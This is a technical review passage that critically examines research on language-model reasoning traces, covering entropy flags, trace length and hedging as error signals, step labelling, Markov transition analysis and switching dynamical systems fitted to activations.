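| Split | 5 | 4–1 | 3–2 | 3–1–1 | 2–2–1 | 2–1–1–1 | 1–1–1–1–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.33 | 1.61 |

To check whether the result depended on the tolerance of 0.01, Zhao tried values from 0 to 0.10 and found the same share of monotone traces and the same difference in accuracy each time. But when the program can read all five answers, no other outcome was possible. The smallest rise in entropy is then 0.105 nats, from a 3–1–1 split to a 2–2–1 split, which is larger than every tolerance Zhao tried.

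If the program can't read some of the answers, entropy can take six more values. Cochran observed all 13 values, the closest two of which are 0.015 nats apart. But only 1.9 per cent of the rises were 0.10 nats or less, so changing the tolerance within that range is still a weak test.

Changing the number of sampled answers is a better check. Zhao tried three, five and ten. The share of monotone traces fell from 84.3 to 73.7 and then 69.8 per cent, because larger samples revealed more rises. The gap in accuracy stayed between 21 and 23 percentage points, though the ten-answer run covered only 212 problems.

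Because entropy can take so few values here, chance can also produce violations. Suppose the model gives its most likely answer with a probability of 0.9 at two successive steps. The chance that all five answers agree at the first step but not at the second is 0.59 × 0.41, or about 24 per cent. The estimated entropy then rises from zero to at least 0.50 nats, although the model's uncertainty hasn't changed.

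Longer traces have more opportunities for entropy to rise. If entropy had a 10 per cent chance of rising at each transition, a trace with two transitions would be monotone 81 per cent of the time, and one with eight only 43 per cent. In Zhao's pilot, 81.2 per cent of traces with up to three steps were monotone, compared with 64.7 per cent of those with at least six. Since hard problems usually need more steps, the flag could predict errors partly because longer traces are flagged more often.

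### Length as a signal of error

Response length alone can be a strong predictor of correctness. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight open-weight models with eight answers per problem. On MATH-500, ranking shorter responses as more likely to be correct gave AUROCs between 0.838 and 0.929. The highest came from Gemma-3-27B, which has had no reasoning training. Length was a weaker predictor on multiple-choice questions, with AUROCs between 0.521 and 0.798.

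Any measure that grows with length may therefore seem to detect errors. Sums and counts clearly grow with length, but a maximum also tends to be higher in a longer series, which is a concern for Chen and colleagues' instability score. Averages don't automatically grow with length but can still be related to it.

For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, fewer hedging words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" predicted a correct answer with an AUROC of 0.807, but trace length alone reached 0.868. After Althoubi corrected the hedging-word count for length, its AUROC was 0.474, slightly worse than guessing.

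The correction removes the part of a signal that length can predict. In this invented example, the two shorter traces are right and the two longer ones are wrong:

| Tokens | Hedging words | Answer | Length rank | Hedging rank | Predicted hedging rank | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | Right | 1 | 2 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 2,000 | 3 | Right | 2 | 1 | 2.1 | −1.1 |
| 3,000 | 8 | Wrong | 3 | 3 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
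| 4,000 | 11 | Wrong | 4 | 4 | 3.7 | 0.3 |

Both right answers come with fewer hedging words than either wrong one, so the raw count has an AUROC of 1. The correction fits a straight line to predict hedging rank from length rank and keeps the residual, the actual hedging rank minus the predicted one. One right answer has a lower residual than both wrong answers, but the other has a higher residual than both, so the corrected AUROC is 0.5.

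Controlling for trace length can remove real information. Suppose a model writes "wait" whenever it is uncertain about a result, and then uses 200 tokens to check it. The uncertainty produces both the hedging word and the extra length, so removing what length predicts also removes the evidence of uncertainty. For Qwen3-8B, the hedging count added little to what length already predicted, but the words may still have reflected uncertainty. The estimate is also imprecise, because only about 4 per cent of the model's answers were wrong, and only 25 of the 500 problems produced more than one wrong answer.

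Correcting for trace length can also turn a weak signal into a strong one. For Gemma-3-12B, the AUROC of the hedging count went from 0.467 to 0.148, low enough that the reversed score would rank traces well. This suggests that among traces of similar length, those with more hedging were more often correct, the opposite of what we would expect if hedging measured doubt.

Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *U-Space*, compare traces of similar length instead of fitting a line. They sort the traces into ten groups by token count, calculate the AUROC within each group and average the results. Across three reasoning models and four benchmarks, the AUROC of length alone fell from 0.686 to 0.524. It didn't fall all the way to 0.5 because traces within a group still differ somewhat in length. The AUROC of the trace's average token entropy fell only from 0.673 to 0.658, so that signal was mostly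 independent of length. The AUROC of maximum token entropy fell by 0.05.

This method doesn't assume a straight-line relationship, but it discards any real information in the differences between groups. The choice of correction can change a result, as *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) found for the geometry of activations.

### Do hedging words add anything?

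Other evidence on hedging is more favourable. In *SELFDOUBT*, Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) tested seven models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. A quarter of the traces contained no hedging words, and these were right 96.1 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent overall.

However, short traces are more likely to contain no hedging words. If these words appeared at random, once every 500 tokens on average, 67 per cent of 200-token traces would have none, compared with 0.2 per cent of 3,000-token traces. In addition, more than half of the traces without hedging were summaries from commercial models, and these summaries may leave out hedging in the original reasoning.

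Pandey and colleagues also divide the number of hedging words by one plus the number of checking words, such as "verify". This ratio had an average AUROC of 0.751, compared with 0.696 for length. Both counts tend to grow with length, so dividing one by the other partly cancels the effect of length. Comparing traces of similar length would show how much of the ratio's advantage remains.

*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) provides a more controlled test, with a regression that adjusts for length, model and problem. On H-ARC, a set of visual puzzles, wrong traces still had about 0.4 more hedging words per 1,000 characters than correct ones. On a second task, the difference was not statistically significant. Hedging can therefore help distinguish wrong traces from correct ones even after accounting for length and difficulty, but not reliably.

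Hedging words are also a poor guide to when a model settles on its answer. Scalena and colleagues found that "wait" and "but" opened sentences about as often after that point as before it.

Models also rarely express doubt in their answers. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3 per cent of wrong answers contained no hedging, and its presence or absence predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.56.

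### Length in the replication

In most cases, the monotone flag was still correlated with correctness after a correction for length. Cochran used the number of points in each entropy series to predict both the flag and correctness, then measured the correlation between the two sets of residuals. It was positive and statistically significant in six of the eight combinations, with values from 0.11 to 0.27 (Zhao had found 0.18 in the pilot). It was close to zero in the other two, Mistral and the distilled reasoning model on MATH-500.

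The number of points is a crude measure of length, however. No series could have more than nine points, but some of Qwen2.5's MATH-500 traces had up to 55 blocks of text, so traces of very different lengths could count as equal. A correction based on token counts might remove more of the signal.

Final entropy also seemed to add information beyond length. In a regression that included the flag and the number of points, it had the largest coefficient in every combination, but its apparent value is inflated because it shares answers with the correctness label.

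Zhao's pilot has the best control for difficulty. It adjusted for trace length, question length, and how often three separate traces agreed on an answer. Monotone traces still had 2.4 times the odds of being right. Repeating this analysis on the full benchmarks would give a firmer estimate.

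## Labelling the steps by what they do

A trace may be long because the model tried many approaches or because it checked one calculation several times. Its length and entropy don't distinguish these cases, so researchers divide the trace into steps and label each one with the activity its text describes.

### Choosing the steps and the labels

There is no standard way to split a trace into steps or to label them. Li and colleagues label whole sentences. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) splits a sentence if its parts do different things, such as stating a result and then proposing to double-check it. *PRISM* (Chang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) splits traces at blank lines and uses only four labels: setup, computation, verification and final answer. *TRACES* (2026) has 13 or 14 step types, made by merging names that a language model suggested. *ReasonOps* (Lee, 2026) groups sentences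 automatically by their first three tokens, which gives seven types.

Schoenfeld's categories, which Li and colleagues adapted, have the longest history. He based them on hundreds of hours of recorded sessions with students. *Understanding the Thinking Process of Reasoning Models* (2025) was the first to apply them to a reasoning model, and Li and colleagues extended the approach to more models and olympiad-level problems.

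Li and colleagues wrote a guidebook that defines each label and lists typical phrases. For example, "Maybe we can try" indicates Explore, and "Let me double-check" indicates Verify. A confident inference without calculation counts as Analyze, and carrying out a calculation counts as Implement.

GPT-5, which labelled the full corpus, often labelled Analyze sentences as Implement. In the hand-labelled sentences, it did this with 225 of the 1,407 that people had labelled Analyze, but made the opposite mistake only 15 times. Across all the hand-labelled sentences, it used Analyze 21 per cent less often than people did and Implement 12 per cent more often. Its count for Explore was within 4 per cent of theirs.

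### When each activity occurs

To compare traces of different lengths, Li and colleagues divide each one into 25 equal parts. For each label, they calculate the share of its tokens that falls in each part. Reading drops off sharply after the start. Analysing, planning and exploring also come mostly early but decline more gradually. Implementing peaks in the middle, and verifying increases towards the end. Monitoring, which covers brief remarks such as "Hmm" and "Let me think", is most common near the beginning and the end. Answers come almost entirely at the end.

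Each curve shows when an activity occurs, but not how common it is. In Qwen3-32B's traces, verifying makes up 10.5 per cent of the tokens and monitoring 1.8 per cent. If a tenth of each fell in the last part of the traces, their curves would be equally high there, even though that part would contain about six times as much verifying. Implementing is probably the most common activity in the middle, because it has the largest share overall and peaks there, but the curves alone don't show this.

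Some of the timing may come from the guidebook, which describes Read as usually the first phase. GPT-5's input includes the preceding text when it labels a sentence, so it may be more likely to label a restatement of the question as Read near the start than halfway through. Labelling sentences without revealing their position would test this.

Averaging can also hide abrupt changes here, as it can with entropy, so the smooth curves don't show that a model changes activity gradually. If every trace switched abruptly from analysing to implementing, at points spread evenly between 30 and 70 per cent of its length, the average would still be a straight slope between those marks.

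The slope would be the same if traces alternated between the two activities and implementing slowly became more common. Alternation does occur. In *Modeling LLM Reasoning Dynamics with Structural Representations*, Karpov, Anokhin and colleagues (2026) found that 78 per cent of 5,142 fully labelled traces left an activity and later returned to it. In a separate sample of 90 traces, with different tasks and a different labelling procedure, only 33 per cent did so.

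### Reasoning models and ordinary models

Qwen3-32B can answer with or without a reasoning trace, so the two modes can be compared within one model. The table shows the share of tokens in each activity, with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o for reference.

| Activity | Qwen3-32B, reasoning | Qwen3-32B, no reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 2.9% | 6.9% | 3.5% | 8.5% |
| Analyze | 25.6% | 13.0% | 30.8% | 22.7% |
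| Plan | 7.8% | 6.8% | 5.7% | 13.0% |
| Implement | 36.9% | 65.8% | 36.4% | 40.8% |
| Explore | 11.6% | 1.0% | 9.2% | 2.6% |
| Verify | 10.5% | 3.4% | 10.2% | 4.8% |
| Monitor | 1.8% | 0.3% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Answer | 3.0% | 2.8% | 2.9% | 6.9% |

The clearest difference is in exploring. Qwen3-32B wrote an average of 1,495 tokens of exploration per problem with reasoning on and 26 with it off. It also wrote more calculation with reasoning on (4,767 tokens against 1,742), although calculation made up a smaller share of the text. The labelling errors are too small to explain these differences.

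The shares depend heavily on the task. On 50 easier problems from GSM8K, verifying made up 56 per cent of Qwen3-32B's reasoning responses and 8 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's.

Li and colleagues looked for sequences of labels that distinguish reasoning traces from ordinary responses. The most distinctive was Explore followed by Monitor. But they recorded only whether each sequence occurred at least once, so the measure also depends on the length of the response. Comparing how often the sequence occurs per transition would control for length.

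In a regression on 500 traces, a larger share of exploring was associated with wrong answers, as was moving from exploring straight to verifying or answering. Moving from exploring to monitoring or analysing was associated with correct answers. Difficulty could again explain part of this, because the regression adjusts for total length but not for how hard each problem is. It also has more than 70 features for only 500 traces, so individual coefficients may not hold up in new data.

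### Counting transitions

A transition matrix shows how often each activity follows each other one. The probability of moving from label *i* to label *j* is the number of times *j* comes directly after *i*, divided by the number of times any label comes directly after *i*:

P(*i* → *j*) = C(*i*, *j*) / Σₖ C(*i*, *k*)

The labels in the pencil trace are Read, Plan, Implement, Implement, Monitor, Read, Implement, Implement, Verify and Answer. These ten labels give nine transitions:

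| From | Labels that come next | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Plan, Implement | 0.5 each |
| Plan | Implement | 1 |
| Implement | Implement (twice), Monitor, Verify | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 |
| Monitor | Read | 1 |
| Verify | Answer | 1 |

The result depends on what counts as a transition. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) merges neighbouring steps with the same label before counting transitions. In the pencil trace, this removes the transitions from Implement to itself, so Monitor and Verify each follow Implement with a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.25.

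The result also depends on how researchers combine traces. If they add up all the counts, long traces carry more weight. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from 75 failed attempts by a model that could use tools. Tool use made up 61.0 per cent of all the steps, but all of those tool-use steps came from one long attempt. The average share per attempt was 1.3 per cent.

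Chang and colleagues compared transitions in correct and incorrect traces from four reasoning models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. In incorrect traces, computation led to verification more often (17.2 per cent of the time, against 13.2 per cent in correct traces), and verification led back to computation less often (28.3 against 34.2 per cent). They conclude that failed traces tend to get stuck in unproductive checking.

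The difference is small, however. One verification step followed another with a probability of 0.466 in incorrect traces and 0.421 in correct ones. If this probability is the same at every step, the average stretch of verification lasts about 1.9 steps in incorrect traces and 1.7 in correct ones (1 divided by the probability of leaving). A model could still return to verification many times in the same trace.

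### Clustering steps automatically

Researchers can also group steps without choosing labels first. Yu, Xiong and colleagues did this in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), using three instruction-tuned models of about 2 to 7 billion parameters on mathematics, factual and commonsense questions. They split each response at markers such as "Step 1:" and summarised the activations at each step in 64 numbers. They then used the k-means algorithm to sort the steps into five clusters, and read the text in each cluster to name it.

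They modelled the sequence of clusters as a first-order Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next step depend only on the current one. To test this, they generated artificial sequences from the transition matrix and compared each cluster's average position in them with its average position in the real traces. The order of the five clusters by average position matched in seven of the nine combinations of model and dataset that they report, but the positions themselves could differ considerably. For Llama on SocialIQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations, the two averages for the last cluster were 3.9 and 6.5 steps.

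This agreement may say little about reasoning, because the clusters partly track how much text the model has written. The 64 numbers are the largest eigenvalues of a matrix that accumulates over the trace:

*G*ₜ = *G*ₜ₋₁ + *X*ₜᵀ*X*ₜ

Here *X*ₜ contains the activations for the tokens in step *t*. Adding a matrix of the form *X*ᵀ*X* can never lower an eigenvalue, so all 64 numbers either rise or stay the same at every step. They therefore roughly track a step's position in the chain, and sorting steps by them will tend to produce early, middle and late clusters whatever the steps do. The cluster names on SocialIQA fit this interpretation. "Option analysis" comes first on average and "scenario description" fourth, although a solver would normally describe the scenario before analysing the options. Clustering each step by its own matrix, without the accumulation, would largely remove this problem.

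The simulation is also a weak test of whether the current step is enough to predict the next one. If clusters usually occur in a fixed order, a first-order chain will reproduce that order even if earlier steps also affect what comes next.

### Memory beyond the current step

In the pencil trace, the current label isn't enough to predict the next one. Both stretches of Implement last two steps, so the first step in a stretch is always followed by another Implement step and the second never is. The first-order matrix gives another Implement step a probability of 0.5 in both cases. Two stretches could easily match in length by chance, but the same comparison can be made across thousands of traces.

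Chang and colleagues found that the probability of a computation step was 0.76 after two computation steps, but 0.58 after a verification step followed by a computation step. They compared models using the Bayesian information criterion, which favours a good fit and penalises extra parameters. A second-order chain, which uses the last two labels, generally did best, even though it has 48 free probabilities and the first-order chain has only 12. In contrast, Harrasse and colleagues found that the first-order model usually did better for regimes fitted to activations.

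Differences between traces can look like memory, though. Suppose half the traces spend 80 per cent of their steps on computation and the other half spend 40 per cent, with verification for the rest. Each step is independent of the others in its trace, so there is no memory. When we combine the traces, a computation step is followed by another with a probability of 0.72 if the step before the pair was computation and 0.56 if it was verification, almost the same gap as in the real data. The earlier label helps predict the next step only because it indicates which kind of trace we are looking at. Labelling errors can have a similar effect, because the earlier label helps to show whether the current one is wrong.

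Karpov and colleagues studied a different kind of memory, namely how long the current activity has lasted. In a first-order chain, the chance of leaving an activity is the same however long it has lasted. *Hidden Semi-Markov Models for Fully Functional Time Series* (2026) explains that this gives the durations a geometric distribution. If the chance of leaving is 0.5, half the stretches last one step, a quarter last two and an eighth last three. A semi-Markov model allows any distribution of durations.

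The real chance of leaving varied widely. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, it rose from 7.6 per cent after one segment of text to 13.5 per cent after 9 to 16 segments. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, it fell from 54.3 to 7.2 per cent.

The rise is better evidence of memory than the much larger fall, because a mix of stretches with different constant chances of ending can make the overall chance fall but never rise. If half of all stretches had a 90 per cent chance of ending at each segment and the other half a 5 per cent chance, the overall chance would fall from 47.5 to about 5 per cent, because only the second kind would last long. The rise on BIG-Bench Hard might still reflect position in the trace, since an activity that has lasted ten segments can't be at the very start.

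Karpov and colleagues also label local events, such as a failed attempt or a completed subgoal, separately from the longer activity around them. A quarter of the verification events occurred while the model was mainly doing something else, such as deriving a result. A scheme with one label per step could record only the check or the derivation. After a failed attempt, the activity changed at the next segment 36.7 per cent of the time, compared with 11.8 per cent at similar points without a failed attempt. The researchers matched these points by model, activity, time in the activity and position in the trace, so those factors can't explain the difference.

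Adding activities and events to the text improved predictions of whether the model would continue its current activity, change it or stop. With these additions, a small neural network predicted better in 70 of 76 groups of traces, and a fine-tuned Qwen model in 74. The median reductions in prediction loss were 7.0 and 9.3 per cent, respectively. Most of the gain came from the activities, but the activity inputs include the current activity as well as its duration, so the gain isn't all due to memory.

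A more direct test used a model that keeps a running record of past events. Erasing this record whenever the activity changed increased the loss from 0.565 to 0.571 nats per step, about 1 per cent. Events from before a change of activity therefore still improve predictions, but only slightly on average. A model that uses only the current step can still summarise which transitions are common, but it is less suitable for predicting when an activity will end or for simulating realistic traces.

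### What the labels measure

Karpov and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Flash label events in 72 segments twice, and the two passes agreed on 384 of 432 labels. This agreement measures consistency rather than accuracy, because a model that misapplies a definition can make the same mistake both times.

Comparing the labels with human ones is a better check, provided that people agree with each other. Lee and colleagues had two people independently label each of 31 traces. The labellers' agreement was 0.885 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. However, the traces were already divided into steps, so this figure doesn't measure agreement on where to divide the text.

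Labels can also improve predictions without being accurate, so better predictions of what a model does next are not evidence that the labels are right. In another experiment, Karpov and colleagues used a small classifier to label events. Only 11 per cent of the events it reported were also in DeepSeek's labels, often because it counted a plan to check something as a completed check. Yet adding the classifier's labels for activities and events reduced the error by 9.5 per cent when predicting whether a separate calculation would finish on time.

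Even an accurate label describes only the text, but the text does contain some information about the quality of the reasoning. Lee and colleagues found that 78 per cent of steps were correct when the model later commented on them favourably, 66 per cent when it expressed uncertainty and 46 per cent when it was negative. A language model judged whether each step was correct using only the earlier steps it built on, so the later comments couldn't have influenced the result.

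But the relations between steps in the text may not match how the model uses those steps. Lee and colleagues labelled these relations too, such as which earlier result a step builds on or checks. For traces by the reasoning model QwQ-32B, they then hid each earlier step from the model and measured how much the probabilities of the words in later steps changed. Linking the steps with large changes matched the labelled relations better than chance, but not significantly better than linking each step to the ones just before it. The model might not use the steps as its text suggests, or hiding one step might be a poor measure of influence, because a later step often repeats the same information.

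## Fitting recurring states to internal activations

Activity labels depend only on the text of a trace, and the model's activations may shift between stages at different points. Researchers have therefore looked for recurring stages in the activations themselves, mainly with switching dynamical systems. *Recurrent switching linear dynamical systems* (2016) presents these systems as a way to break a complicated series into simple, recurring patterns of movement.

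### How a switching dynamical system works

Harrasse and colleagues use a small neural network, the encoder, to compress each sentence's activation vector to a short list of numbers, *z*. They train the encoder with CEBRA, a method from neuroscience that places neighbouring sentences of a trace close together and pushes apart sentences that are far from each other in the trace or come from different problems.

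Each sentence also has a hidden regime *s*, one of *K* possibilities. The regimes follow a first-order Markov chain:

P(*s*ₜ₊₁ = *j* | *s*ₜ = *i*) = *T*ᵢⱼ

Each regime updates *z* by its own linear rule, *Az* + *b* plus noise. If *z* were a single number, the rule 0.5*z* + 1 would take it from 0 to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, approaching 2. After a switch to the rule 0.5*z* − 1, it would approach −2.

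The researchers don't know the regimes or the rules beforehand, so they estimate both with expectation–maximisation. The algorithm starts from a rough guess, then repeats two steps. It first uses the current rules to calculate how probable each regime is at each sentence, given the whole trace. It then refits each rule by least squares, giving more weight to sentences that probably belong to that regime, and updates the switching probabilities in *T*. After 50 rounds, it assigns each sentence to its most probable regime. The researchers choose *K* by repeating this for different values and comparing the results with the Bayesian information criterion.

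In the pencil example, suppose one rule sends *z* to (1, 0) and the other to (0, 1), with noise of standard deviation 0.3 in each coordinate. Step 7 is at (0.9, 0.1), which is about 7,000 times as likely under the first rule. If the second regime was active at step 6 and regimes persist with a probability of 0.8, the odds still favour a switch to the first by about 1,800 to 1. But a step at (0.5, 0.5) would fit both rules equally well, so if we ignore later steps, the algorithm would give the old regime a probability of 0.8, based entirely on the fitted persistence.

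### The earlier version

Carson and Reisizadeh had already fitted such a system in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, using eight ordinary models of 2 to 70 billion parameters. They compressed the activations with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions with the most variation. Forty directions captured about half of the total variation.

A single linear rule predicted about 51 per cent of the variation in the next sentence's activations, and a system with four regimes predicted 68 per cent. In the ablation tests, which are a fairer comparison because both models used the same 40 dimensions, one regime predicted 58 per cent and four predicted 74 per cent.

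The fitted rules transferred well between tasks but poorly between models. A system fitted to Llama-2-70B on GSM8K predicted 73 per cent of the variation on that benchmark and 65 per cent on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. It predicted only 48 per cent for Mistral-7B on GSM8K.

The data also say little about how long regimes last. The 9,800 traces contained about 40,000 transitions between sentences, or roughly four per trace.

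### Are the regimes of reasoning models more persistent?

Harrasse and colleagues compared four base models with reasoning models built from them, on GSM8K, MATH-500, SVAMP and MMLU-Pro. Three of the reasoning models are distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, and the fourth is QwQ-32B. The table gives averages over the benchmarks, with the base model first. The last column is calculated from the two before it, as explained below.

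| Pair | Transition structure | Regimes in use | Chance of staying | Chance of staying − 1/regimes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.48 → 0.60 | 4.60 → 4.65 | 0.70 → 0.82 | 0.48 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.39 → 0.61 | 2.60 → 5.30 | 0.78 → 0.79 | 0.40 → 0.60 |
| Qwen-14B | 0.43 → 0.58 | 3.00 → 5.80 | 0.78 → 0.77 | 0.45 → 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-32B / QwQ-32B | 0.55 → 0.60 | 5.25 → 5.59 | 0.74 → 0.79 | 0.55 → 0.61 |

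The number of regimes in use is *e* raised to the entropy of the time spent in each. The chance of staying is the probability that the next sentence has the same regime. This probability rose clearly for Llama-8B, somewhat for the largest pair, and hardly at all for the other two. The paper's title says that reasoning fine-tuning "induces persistent latent policy states", but the base models' regimes are already persistent in these averages.

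The averages for Qwen-1.5B combine increases and decreases. The chance of staying in the same regime rose from 0.67 to 0.82 on GSM8K and from 0.69 to 0.85 on SVAMP, but fell from 0.88 to 0.75 on MATH-500 and from 0.89 to 0.76 on MMLU-Pro. On both benchmarks where it fell, the base model used only two regimes.

Transition structure rose in all four pairs, which Harrasse and colleagues consider their most consistent result. Transition structure is the average total variation distance between each row of *T* and the uniform distribution over regimes. If staying is the only outcome in a row with a probability above 1/*K*, that distance equals the probability of staying minus 1/*K*. All eight reported values are within 0.02 of this difference, as the last column of the table shows.

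The measure effectively compares persistence with chance. It rose for the two smaller Qwen pairs because the reasoning models used about twice as many regimes, which put a 0.78 probability of staying in the same regime further above chance. It doesn't show whether one regime tends to lead to another. With five regimes and a 0.8 chance of staying, the probability of moving to any other regime can't exceed 0.2, so every possible order of regimes gets the same score.

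With five regimes fitted to every model, the reasoning model in each of the three smaller pairs was more likely than the base model to stay in its current regime on all four benchmarks. For Qwen-1.5B on SVAMP, the chance of staying rose from 0.59 in the base model to 0.84 in the reasoning model. This seems to support the paper's title, but a theorem in the same paper suggests another explanation. If we split a regime with a 0.8 chance of staying into two identical copies and choose between them at random at each step, the fit is exactly as good, but each copy has only a 0.4 chance of following itself. Some of the base models appear to need only two or three regimes, so fitting five could artificially lower their chance of staying.

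A training experiment also counts against a simple rise in persistence. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 100,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and fitted the system at several points during training. In the first quarter of the run, the number of regimes in use rose from 5 to 6 on GSM8K and from 2 to 9 on MATH-500. The chance of staying in the same regime fell over the run. They suggest that persistence may need longer training or changes to all the weights.

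They also propose that rewards for correct answers favour persistence, because a model earns more by following one strategy through to the end. That theory applies to models trained with reinforcement learning, but the three distilled models learned from DeepSeek-R1's traces, so at most they could have copied its persistence from those.

### Controls for order, compression and correctness

Reasoning models solve more problems, so their regimes might last longer because correct traces are steadier. Harrasse and colleagues tested this by keeping only the GSM8K problems that both models in a pair had solved. With five regimes per model, the reasoning models still stayed in one regime longer on average. The average stretch was 4.73 sentences in the reasoning model and 2.18 in the base model for the Qwen-1.5B pair, and 8.65 and 2.86 for the Qwen-14B pair. Correctness therefore can't explain the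 difference, but splitting the base models' regimes too finely still might.

The second control shuffled the sentences within each trace before fitting the system. For the reasoning version of Qwen-14B on GSM8K, the average stretch fell from 7.98 to 3.04 sentences. The gap between reasoning and base models shrank or reversed in all 12 combinations. The regimes therefore depend on the order of the activations, not only on where they lie. However, shuffling would also destroy a gradual drift that had no regimes.

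After shuffling, the switching system also predicted the next step worse than a single linear rule did. A switching system can copy a single rule by using it in every regime, so the shortfall must come partly from overfitting or a bad solution found during fitting. Its size therefore doesn't measure how much temporal structure the real traces contain.

The encoder could also create persistence, because its training pulls neighbouring sentences together. In the third control, the researchers trained it on random pairs of non-adjacent sentences from the same trace. The chance of staying in the same regime fell from 0.74 to 0.50 for the base Qwen-14B on GSM8K, but only from 0.82 to 0.76 for the reasoning model. So the usual training inflates persistence, at least in some base models, but it doesn't produce the gap between the models. But because the new pairs still came from the same trace,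 the encoder could learn to group whole traces together, which would also keep each trace in one regime.

Removing a setting that favours persistence in the fitting algorithm made almost no difference.

None of these controls holds trace length constant, and length could greatly affect the chance of staying in the same state from one sentence to the next. Suppose the activations drift smoothly from the question to the answer and the algorithm cuts the path into five equal parts. In a 10-sentence trace, each part lasts two sentences and the chance of staying is 5/9, or 0.56. In a 40-sentence trace, each part lasts eight sentences and the chance is 35/39, or 0.90. These match the lowest and highest values in the comparison of correct answers, 0.56 for the base Qwen-1.5B and 0.90 for the reasoning Qwen-14B. Comparing traces with similar numbers of sentences would test this explanation. Running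 both models on the same text would also remove differences in style.

### The Markov test

The system assumes that the next regime depends only on the current one. If so, multiplying the matrix *T* by itself should give the transition probabilities over two sentences. With two regimes and a 0.8 chance of staying in each, the chance of being in the same regime two sentences later should be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68. A higher observed figure would suggest that some stretches are more persistent than others.

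Harrasse and colleagues measured how far the observed two-step matrices were from the predicted ones, for both the original and shuffled regime sequences. The reasoning models' original sequences came much closer to the prediction than the shuffled ones did, while the base models gave more mixed results. But a shuffled sequence has no memory, so it would match the prediction almost perfectly if the researchers computed that prediction from the shuffled sequence's own transition matrix. The comparison therefore shows that order matters, which is much weaker than showing that one step of memory is enough.

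Their comparison of first- and second-order chains is more direct, and it usually favoured the first-order one. The fitting algorithm may have influenced this result, because it assumes a first-order chain when it assigns the regimes. The penalty for complexity is also large, since with five regimes a second-order chain has 100 free probabilities and a first-order chain has 20. Either factor could help explain why Chang and colleagues found a second-order chain for text labels, which don't depend on a fitted chain.

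### Regimes or gradual change

A model that can only describe a series as a sequence of states can find states where there are none. *A cautious user's guide in applying HMMs to physical systems* (Schweiger, Saurabh and Pressé, 2025) demonstrates this with hidden Markov models, which treat each measurement as noise around the level of a hidden state. In a simulation of a particle moving randomly in a single well, with no separate states to find, the Bayesian information criterion chose three states, and a different fitting method also reported several. In a system with two wells, very frequent and precise measurements led the criterion to choose five states, the maximum allowed. Coarser or noisier measurements reduced the number to two.

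Switching dynamical systems are less prone to this error because they allow movement within a regime, so one regime may be enough for a simple smooth path. Curved or gradually changing movement is still a problem. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems for learning the latent components of neural dynamics* (2022) simulated a system that blended smoothly from one rotation to another. A switching model with two regimes recovered neither rotation and jumped erratically between two similar, incorrect rules. *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems* (2024) adds that these models can flicker between regimes when a path runs close to a boundary.

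Several regimes fit the activations better than one, which shows that a single linear rule is inadequate but not that the network switches between separate states. A stronger test would compare the switching model with a flexible model that has no discrete states, using traces that were not used to fit either one.

Carson and Reisizadeh came close to this in a study of misinformation. They inserted false claims into the reasoning of two models and predicted the activations at the next step. According to their results table, a system with three regimes predicted 72 per cent of the variation for Llama-2-70B, compared with 48 per cent for a recurrent neural network and 35 per cent for a linear model. (The paper's text gives higher figures for the two alternatives.) This is the best evidence here for discrete regimes. But the false claims came suddenly from outside the models' own reasoning,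 and the models' belief in them tended to be near 0 or 1, so a system that switches between regimes may fit these traces better than it would fit ordinary reasoning.

The regimes also depend on how researchers compress the activations. When Harrasse and colleagues used PCA instead of CEBRA, they still found a difference between base and reasoning models, but the regimes were more fragmented and much less persistent. If the regimes were distinct states of the network, we would expect their durations to depend less on the compression method.

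Chang and colleagues use "regime" differently, for groups of a single step's activations across the model's layers. They test whether the group at the last layer predicts the next activity. In one 7-billion-parameter model on GPQA-Diamond, a setup step was followed by more setup 80 per cent of the time when its last-layer activations fell in one group and 35 per cent when they fell in another. These regimes describe stages of computation within a step, so they can't be used to confirm that a state persists from sentence to sentence.

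The regimes partly correspond to activities in the text. For the reasoning version of Qwen-1.5B, one regime contained 78 per cent of the sentences that another model had labelled as managing uncertainty and 68 per cent of those labelled as self-checking. It would help to know what share of all sentences that regime contains, because a regime with 60 per cent of them would contain most of the sentences for almost any activity.

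### Swapping labels and steering a model

When Harrasse and colleagues shuffled the regime labels, which affects only the fitted equations, predictions became much worse, especially in later layers. This was nearly certain to happen, because each equation is the best fit to its own sentences, and one fitted to other sentences will usually do worse. The same would happen if we approximated a smooth curve with two straight lines and then swapped the lines.

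The transplantation test changes a base language model's activations while it writes, without changing its weights. Every 20 tokens, the program compresses the base model's current activation with the reasoning model's encoder and finds the nearest regime. It looks up the most likely next regime and calculates how the predicted next position would change if that regime were certain. It then converts this change into a small push on the activations.

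The researchers tried this steering on problems that the base model had failed in all eight attempts. Steered Qwen-1.5B solved 60 per cent of these problems from GSM8K, 24 per cent from MATH-500 and 22 per cent from SVAMP at least once in eight new attempts. Steered Llama-8B solved 46 per cent from GSM8K, 33 per cent from MATH-500 and 28 per cent from MMLU-Pro.

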